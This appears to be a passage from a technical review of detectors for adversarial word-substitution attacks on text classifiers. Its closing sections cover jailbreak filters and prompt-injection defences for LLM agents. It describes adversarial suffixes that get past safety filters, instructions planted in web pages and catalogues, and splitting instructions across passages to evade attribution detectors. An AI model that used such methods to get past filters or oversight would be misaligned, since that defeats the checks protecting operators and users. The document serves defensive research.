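This is still a weak adaptive test by the standard that Tramèr and colleagues set. The preprint mentions no change to how the attacks choose words. In their published form, the attacks choose replacements mainly for their effect on the classifier, so the detector would only affect when the search stops. An attack designed for TextDefense would also use the entropy score to guide its search. The threat model also covers attackers with access to the classifier's internals, but most of the nine attacks tested use only its outputs.

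However, an attack with an added detection check still gets some indirect guidance toward evading TextDefense, because a search for higher confidence in the wrong label also tends to lower the entropy score. This could explain why the attacks did so much better than results on the fixed set suggested. Knowledge of the detector may not have helped them much, since high-confidence attacks weaken TextDefense even without it.

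Shen's team don't report how many queries the nine attacks made, which is the main omission from the results. Computing the full entropy score takes a query per word, and an attacker would have to repeat this for every version worth checking. A service that limits the number of queries might stop such an attack before it succeeds, but without the query counts, it's unclear from the test how much protection a limit would give.

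### Comparison with adversarial training

An alternative to detection is to train the classifier itself on altered texts, which is known as adversarial training. Shen and colleagues compared TextDefense, at a threshold of 0.06, with two such methods. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains on blends of a word's vector with those of its synonyms, and A2T trains on the output of the fast attack of the same name. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of words changed:

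| Protection | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9%, 28% | 94.7%, 10% | 92.2%, 8% |
| DNE | 75.4%, 32% | 82.9%, 10% | 76.2%, 7% |
| A2T | 66.5%, 29% | 86.6%, 15% | 85.5%, 10% |
| TextDefense | 54.2%, 42% | 59.5%, 15% | 45.8%, 12% |

TextDefense cut attackers' average success rate from 90% to 53%, while the two training methods cut it to 78% and 80%. Attackers also had to change more words against TextDefense, although TextFooler changed almost as many against A2T.

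The comparison favours TextDefense in two ways. First, an ordinary attack automatically adapts to an adversarially trained classifier, because it queries that classifier whenever it tries a replacement. If TextDefense's detector only decides when the same search stops, then only the classifier guides the search. Second, an adversarially trained classifier labels every text it receives, whereas TextDefense at this threshold rejects about a tenth of the clean ones.

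An operator can use a detector and adversarial training together, since the detector can screen inputs to an adversarially trained classifier. That combination would be worth testing, but the preprint doesn't include it.

### Does the word limit explain the two results for TextFooler?

TextFooler's success rate against TextDefense at a threshold of 0.06 is 30.8% in the nine-attack test but 59.5% in the comparison with adversarial training. Shen's team say that they took the second set of figures from the first test, yet none of the three attacks matches:

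| Attack | No detector, nine-attack test | No detector, comparison | Threshold 0.06, nine-attack test | Threshold 0.06, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69.4% | 83.9% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| TextFooler | 82.9% | 94.7% | 30.8% | 59.5% |
| PWWS | 81.3% | 92.2% | 23.3% | 45.8% |

The word limit is the likely explanation. TextBugger changed an average of 42% of the words in the comparison, so the comparison can't have limited changes to 20% of each text. Removing the limit should raise success rates, and more so when a detector is present, because the attacker then needs more changes. The table is consistent with both predictions.

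We can calculate whether the limit explains the whole gap. An attack that replaces words one by one makes the same replacements in the same order, with or without a limit, until it reaches the limit. On the same texts, a 20% limit would therefore only turn the successes that needed more changes into failures.

For TextFooler, 48% of the successful attacks in the comparison would need to have exceeded the limit. Successful attacks changed 15.4% of the words on average, so this is possible if the rest averaged no more than 11%. For PWWS, 49% would need to have exceeded the limit. Its average was only 12.2%, so the rest could have averaged at most 4.6%. That is hard to believe, because PWWS changed 8.5% of the words on average even when it had no detector to evade.

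The two experiments probably differed in more than the word limit. Almost all the success rates in the nine-attack test correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 480, while those for TextDefense in the comparison correspond to whole numbers out of 472. The researchers may have used a different sample of reviews, classifier or dataset, and the preprint doesn't name the dataset for either experiment. The word limit could explain most of the TextFooler gap but is unlikely to explain all of the PWWS gap.

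The higher figures are the safer guide for an operator whose attackers don't care about style. The reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues showed that people can often recognise the right label even in heavily altered texts, and a spammer or abusive commenter may be content with text that reads badly as long as people understand it. A limit of 20% is more realistic for an attacker who needs polished prose, such as someone planting fake reviews.

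### Con-Detect and other tests

Hassan and colleagues tested Con-Detect, a detector that adds up the words' contributions, against blind, aware and adaptive attackers. Blind attackers don't know about the detector. Separating aware from adaptive attackers is useful in principle, because an attacker can know that a detector exists without redesigning the attack around it.

The success rates given earlier, between 0% and about 70%, cover all three kinds of attacker. Even in the worst case, attackers needed twice as many queries and had to change 50% more words. Hassan's team conclude from this that the detector is hard to evade.

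That conclusion seems too generous, since the worst-case attacker still succeeded seven times out of ten. The increases in queries and changed words are also modest in absolute terms. TextFooler would need about 2,270 queries per film review and change about 9% of the words if the same increases applied to its original results. The longer search could deter someone who pays for each query or has to avoid attracting attention, but a reader might not notice the additional changes.

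FGWS detects adversarial text by replacing rare words with common synonyms, but attackers don't have to choose rare words. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) notes that earlier work on detecting adversarial text had considered only attackers unaware of the detector. The paper also tested attackers who could access the detector and attack it along with a news classifier. Against these attackers, the classifier with FGWS did little better than an undefended one, although FGWS does well on fixed sets of PWWS texts.

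The paper's own detector, RS&V, makes copies of a text with words replaced by randomly chosen synonyms, then takes a vote among the classifier's labels for the copies. It stayed effective in the same test. The proposed explanation is that the randomness makes it harder for the attacker to judge which replacements are working.

This may be a real advantage, or the attack may have been too weak. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way to test randomised defences, in which the attacker averages over many runs to see the typical result instead of the noise. A defence that holds only against attackers who don't do this offers less protection than it appears to. The same doubt applies to the faster version of TextDefense, which scores a random sample of words.

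*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for its detector, MLMD, which masks words, fills the gaps with a language model and checks how the classifier's output changes. Normal texts should change little in this process because the language model has learned what normal text looks like. An adaptive attacker would therefore need a text that fools the classifier and also resembles the normal text the language model has learned. According to the paper, this should make attacks much harder or even impossible, depending on how well the model has learned normal text.

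The constraint is real, but the argument doesn't show how many texts satisfy both conditions. BERT-Attack and BAE already produce replacements that fit their context, and only a search can show how often texts with these replacements also pass the detector.

### Detectors tested only on fixed sets

Mosca and colleagues call adaptive attacks on WDR a priority for future work. They expect detectors like theirs to inspire attacks that change the logits without depending on a few words. Such attacks could plausibly evade WDR, because the first few entries in its sorted list had the most influence on its decisions. TextDefense might still detect them, because it responds to moderate effects spread over many words. The two detectors could therefore complement each other, though neither paper tests them together.

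The experiments in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* cover 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Each combination has 5,000 generated texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and the only adversarial texts kept were those that had fooled the classifier. None of the attacks used the detector when choosing their changes to the text. GPS did well on some attacks that were missing from its training data, but this isn't evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, which choose their changes in response to the detector.

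RTD-Guard's tests give attackers even less opportunity to adapt to the detector. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the classifier and run standard word-level attacks, but they don't consider one who knows about the detector. All their adversarial texts come from the benchmark that Yoo and colleagues published in 2022, four years before RTD-Guard appeared. They still call the detector "future-proof", and the limitation they discuss is that it needs a language model trained for the right language. Keeping the method secret would help little, because ELECTRA, the model that picks out suspicious words, is publicly available.

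RTD-Guard has not been tested against an attacker that searches against the detector itself. In that harder test, TextFooler succeeded against TextDefense on 31% or 60% of texts, which looks far worse than RTD-Guard's results. But RTD-Guard's results come from fixed sets, where TextDefense also did well against TextFooler.

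## False alarms, query cost and practical use

An operator who puts TextDefense in front of a classifier has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Shen and colleagues tried four thresholds on adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler, mixed with an equal number of clean texts. The first three columns below give their results. The other three apply those results to 10,000 incoming texts, of which 1 in 100 is adversarial:

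| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 100 | 1,683 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 98 | 1,386 | 7% |
| 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 97 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 95 | 891 | 10% |

In the balanced test, 91% of the flags at 0.07 were right. The share drops to about 10% here because there are 99 clean texts for every adversarial one, and the detector flags 9% of them. If b is the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, the general formula is

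share of flags that are right = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.07, it gives 54% if 1 text in 10 is adversarial and 1% if only 1 in 1,000 is.

Lowering the threshold from 0.07 to 0.04 catches five more attacks and adds 792 false alarms. In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, a higher threshold of 0.09 caught 74% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean texts, so still only about 13% of flags would be right. For half the flags to be right when 95% of attacks are caught, the false positive rate would have to be just under 1%, which none of their published thresholds achieves.

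Other detectors share this weakness. Zhu and colleagues compare detectors at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, even if a detector caught every attack, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Their comparison doesn't show which detector is best at the much lower false positive rates that an operator with few attackers would want.

The false positive rate in deployment could also differ from the rate in tests. At a threshold of 0.07, TextDefense flagged 13% of the clean texts in the test with BAE, but only 5% in the one with the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. A clean text's score doesn't depend on which attack is later run on it, so the two tests probably contained different clean texts. BAE succeeded on 41% of texts and the other attack on 97%. If each test kept only the originals of successful attacks, the BAE test would have had a larger share of texts close to the decision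 boundary, where false alarms are likely. A deployed detector also receives clean texts that resist every attack, which should lower the rate, and clean texts that the classifier mislabels or classifies with low confidence, which should raise it.

### What to do with a flag

The simplest response is to reject flagged text. A company that summarises thousands of product reviews may not mind losing 9% of the clean ones, but the loss won't be random. Lukewarm reviews lie closer to the decision boundary, so discarding flagged texts could make customers' opinions look more extreme than they are. On a comment site, rejection would block about nine innocent people for every attacker. The attacker would also learn that the text had failed, and could use that to search for one that passes.

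A weak flag is more useful when people review the flagged texts. At a threshold of 0.07, nine flags in ten are wrong, but moderators would find 95 of the 100 attacks by reading 986 of the 10,000 texts. If they read the same number at random, they would find about 10.

When there are only two labels, switching the label of every flagged text would correct the successful attacks among them, since a successful attack always produces the wrong label. In the example, this would correct 95 labels but make up to 891 correct labels wrong.

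Repair is safer because the classifier classifies the text again. RTD-Guard already queries the classifier with the suspicious words masked, so an operator could use the label of the masked text without another query. If a clean text keeps its label after masking, the false alarm does no harm. However, word replacement in TextShield (2023) made the classifier less accurate on clean reviews. TextDefense has no repair step, and deleting its highest-scoring words would not reliably undo an attack because they are not always the altered ones.

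### The cost of one query per word

With one query per word and one for the intact text, TextDefense needs 89 queries for an average Amazon review and 229 for an average film review. To reduce the cost, Shen and colleagues score a random sample of the words:

| Words scored | Queries | AUC on Amazon reviews | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.965 | 0.027 |
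| all (88 on average) | 89 | 0.975 | 0.223 |

Each query takes about 2.5 milliseconds in every row, so the run time depends almost entirely on the number of queries. Scoring 10 words cuts the time by 88% and lowers the AUC by only 0.01. Sampling made hardly any difference to the AUC on the two datasets of toxic comments.

Surprisingly, two words are nearly enough to detect an attack. If an attacker has changed a tenth of the words, two words chosen at random will both be unaltered about 81% of the time, so most of the evidence must come from words the attacker didn't change. This fits the explanation that a text near the decision boundary is sensitive to almost any deletion.

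However, the AUC may not reflect a problem with very small samples. In the complaint about the broken plastic ring, one word scored about 0.15 and the rest scored near zero. That word adds little to the entropy score when the score is averaged over the whole text. If it is one of two words in the sample, it raises the entropy score to 0.14, twice the highest recommended threshold, and the detector flags a clean text. Shen and colleagues report only AUCs for their samples, so an operator who uses sampling should measure the false positive rate again and probably choose a new threshold.

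### Run times of the detectors

Zhu and colleagues timed several detectors on the same 2,444 news texts, using one graphics card:

| Method | Total seconds | Compared with the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.9 | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 | 4 times |
| RDE | 63.9 | 7 times |
| FGWS | 78.3 | 9 times |
| Perplexity | 123.1 | 14 times |
| GradMask | 168.3 | 19 times |
| WDR | 384.1 | 43 times |

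WDR takes about as long as expected from its number of queries. The median news story in this dataset has 44 words, and 45 queries per text would take about 400 seconds. GradMask's time is harder to explain, because it needs only two runs of the classifier and one gradient computation. Computing a gradient usually takes about as long as two more runs, so a well-optimised version might take closer to 40 seconds.

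TextDefense isn't in this comparison, but by the same arithmetic it would take roughly 400 seconds with every word, 98 with 10 words and 27 with two. The two-word version could therefore be slightly faster than RTD-Guard, which spends about half of its time on the classifier and half on ELECTRA. With a much slower classifier, RTD-Guard would be faster, because it makes two queries instead of three and ELECTRA would add little to the total time.

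Run times from different papers are not comparable. In the TextDefense preprint, Shen and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds per text for FGWS, while Zhu and colleagues' figure for the same method works out to 0.03 seconds, more than 100 times faster. Shen and colleagues also measured 0.03 seconds for DISP and 1.9 seconds for TextShield-2020, and reported that FGWS needed 78 gigabytes to store its table of word similarities.

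GPS can also save time by masking fewer words. The tests in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* masked 20 words, but masking five kept over 98% of the performance reached with 50. Depending on the dataset and the number of masked words, GPS took 28 to 249 seconds, compared with 51 to 86 for the sharpness detector and 111 to 233 for the 2023 TextShield.

### Online classifiers and small substitutes

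A customer of an online classifier has to pay for each query and wait for each reply. Shen and colleagues used borrowed attacks on their three online services because the services replied too slowly to attack directly. The results for each service were:

| Service | Accuracy on clean reviews | AUC of TextDefense |
|---|---|---|
| Symanto | 90% | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| NLPTown | 97% | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| CardiffNLP | 93% | 0.88 to 0.95 |

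TextDefense works without access to a service's internals, but these tests don't show that it is practical for a customer. Slow replies are just as much of a problem for a detector that needs 89 replies per review. The researchers also excluded services that process the classifier's scores before returning them, and some customers will have to use one.

For very large classifiers, Shen and colleagues recommend running the detector on a small substitute model. They base this on their experiment with substitute classifiers, but that experiment counted only texts that fooled both models.

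If a text fooled only the large classifier, the small substitute would label it correctly, and the deletion scores computed with the substitute might look normal, so the detector could miss the attack. An operator could flag texts on which the two models disagree, which takes one query to the small model per text. But the models would also disagree on some clean texts, and when attacks are rare, false alarms on even a few per cent of clean texts would outnumber the attacks.

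### What carries over to large language models

An operator can also use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, to label texts, and these classifiers need protection too. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents two automated attacks in which LLMs write adversarial texts, and reports that these attacks work better than random changes. There seems to be no published test of whether word-by-word deletion scores can detect adversarial texts that fool an LLM classifier. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both leave LLMs to future work.

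The formula would also work with an LLM if it returned a probability for each possible label. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since 89 LLM calls per review would be too expensive for most uses. If the model reasons before it answers, its reasoning may change from one run to the next, so its confidence could change even when no word has been deleted. The operator would have to average over several runs to separate this variation from the effect of deleting a word.

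Most research on attacks against LLMs concerns a different problem, jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to make the model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The jailbreak detection method closest to a plain confidence test is the one in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025). It puts an instruction to respond affirmatively before the prompt and flags the prompt if the model's confidence in the first token of its reply is low. The check uses the model's normal run, so it needs no extra queries.

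*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier defence, erase-and-check, against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter labels it safe. The method removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a chosen limit, and runs the filter on each shortened prompt. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

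This gives a guarantee that the detectors described so far lack. If the attacker has added 15 tokens and the limit is 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request. An attack within the limit therefore fails if the filter recognises the original as harmful, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The LLM Llama 2 recognised 92% of harmful requests when used as the filter, and a DistilBERT classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 test requests.

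The guarantee doesn't cover word replacement. Deleting "tough" from the altered film review doesn't bring back "worst", so no shortened version matches the original text. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks that rewrite the whole request, which *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) calls prompt-level attacks.

Erase-and-check also becomes slow when the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a limit of six added tokens, there are 7 versions to check if the added tokens must be at the end, 106 if they can be any unbroken block, and 60,460 if they can be scattered. In the experiments, the DistilBERT filter took 28 seconds per prompt to check for up to six scattered tokens.

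Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With additions at the end and a limit of 20, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, about 24% of its flags would be correct, compared with 10% for TextDefense, so most would still be false alarms. The DistilBERT version made fewer mistakes, probably because its training included shortened safe prompts, and was up to 20 times faster. Evidently, a small trained filter in front of an LLM can do better than a general-purpose LLM used for the same job.

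Kumar and colleagues also tested GreedyEC, which needs less computation and is the closest method in this literature to deletion scores. It tries deleting each token in turn, keeps the deletion that most raises the filter's confidence that the prompt is harmful, and repeats this on the shortened prompt. Without deletions, adding 12 tokens made the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful prompt. With nine rounds of deletion, the filter detected over 94% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones.

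GreedyEC has two advantages over TextDefense. It only needs to look for harmful prompts labeled safe, because nobody gains from making a safe prompt look harmful. It also removes several tokens in succession, so it can find added tokens that jointly support the wrong label. That may be why it worked even though the attack kept raising the score for "safe" after the label first changed. But the attack targeted only the filter, and GreedyEC has no guarantee against one that also targets the deletion procedure.

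The closest test on a current LLM removes whole passages instead of words. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, protect agents, which are LLMs that can take actions such as sending messages. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. When the agent proposes a risky action Y, CausalArmor scores each part X of the agent's input:

score of X = [log P(Y | whole input) − log P(Y | input without X)] / number of tokens in Y

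The detector raises an alarm if a passage from an outside source scores higher than the user's own request. Many commercial LLMs don't return the probabilities needed to compute these scores, so a smaller open model computes them, much as Shen and colleagues propose for TextDefense. Models with more than 12 billion parameters detected attacks almost perfectly, while those below about 8 billion missed more.

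In one test, an attacking LLM read the conversation and planted instructions in a shop's product catalogue. Attacks on an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 4% with CausalArmor. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell only from 74% to 71%, and its response time rose by 38%. CausalArmor repairs a suspicious passage instead of rejecting it. Another LLM removes the instructions, and the agent decides again without its earlier reasoning.

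CausalArmor's success doesn't transfer directly to reviews or comments. It can compare an untrusted passage with a trusted request, but every word of a review comes from one author, who may be the attacker. CausalArmor also needs only one deletion per passage, and only when the agent proposes a risky action.

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a related defence that weakens outside text instead of removing it, but still trades some usefulness for security. With the mildest setting, 12% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks. The default setting stopped every attack in the test, but the agent completed only 71% of ordinary tasks.

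Kim and colleagues warn that redundancy is a problem here too, because an attacker could spread the malicious instructions over several passages so that removing any one of them has little effect. They advise operators to keep the scoring model secret or change it regularly, because an attacker who knew which model it was could optimise an attack against it.
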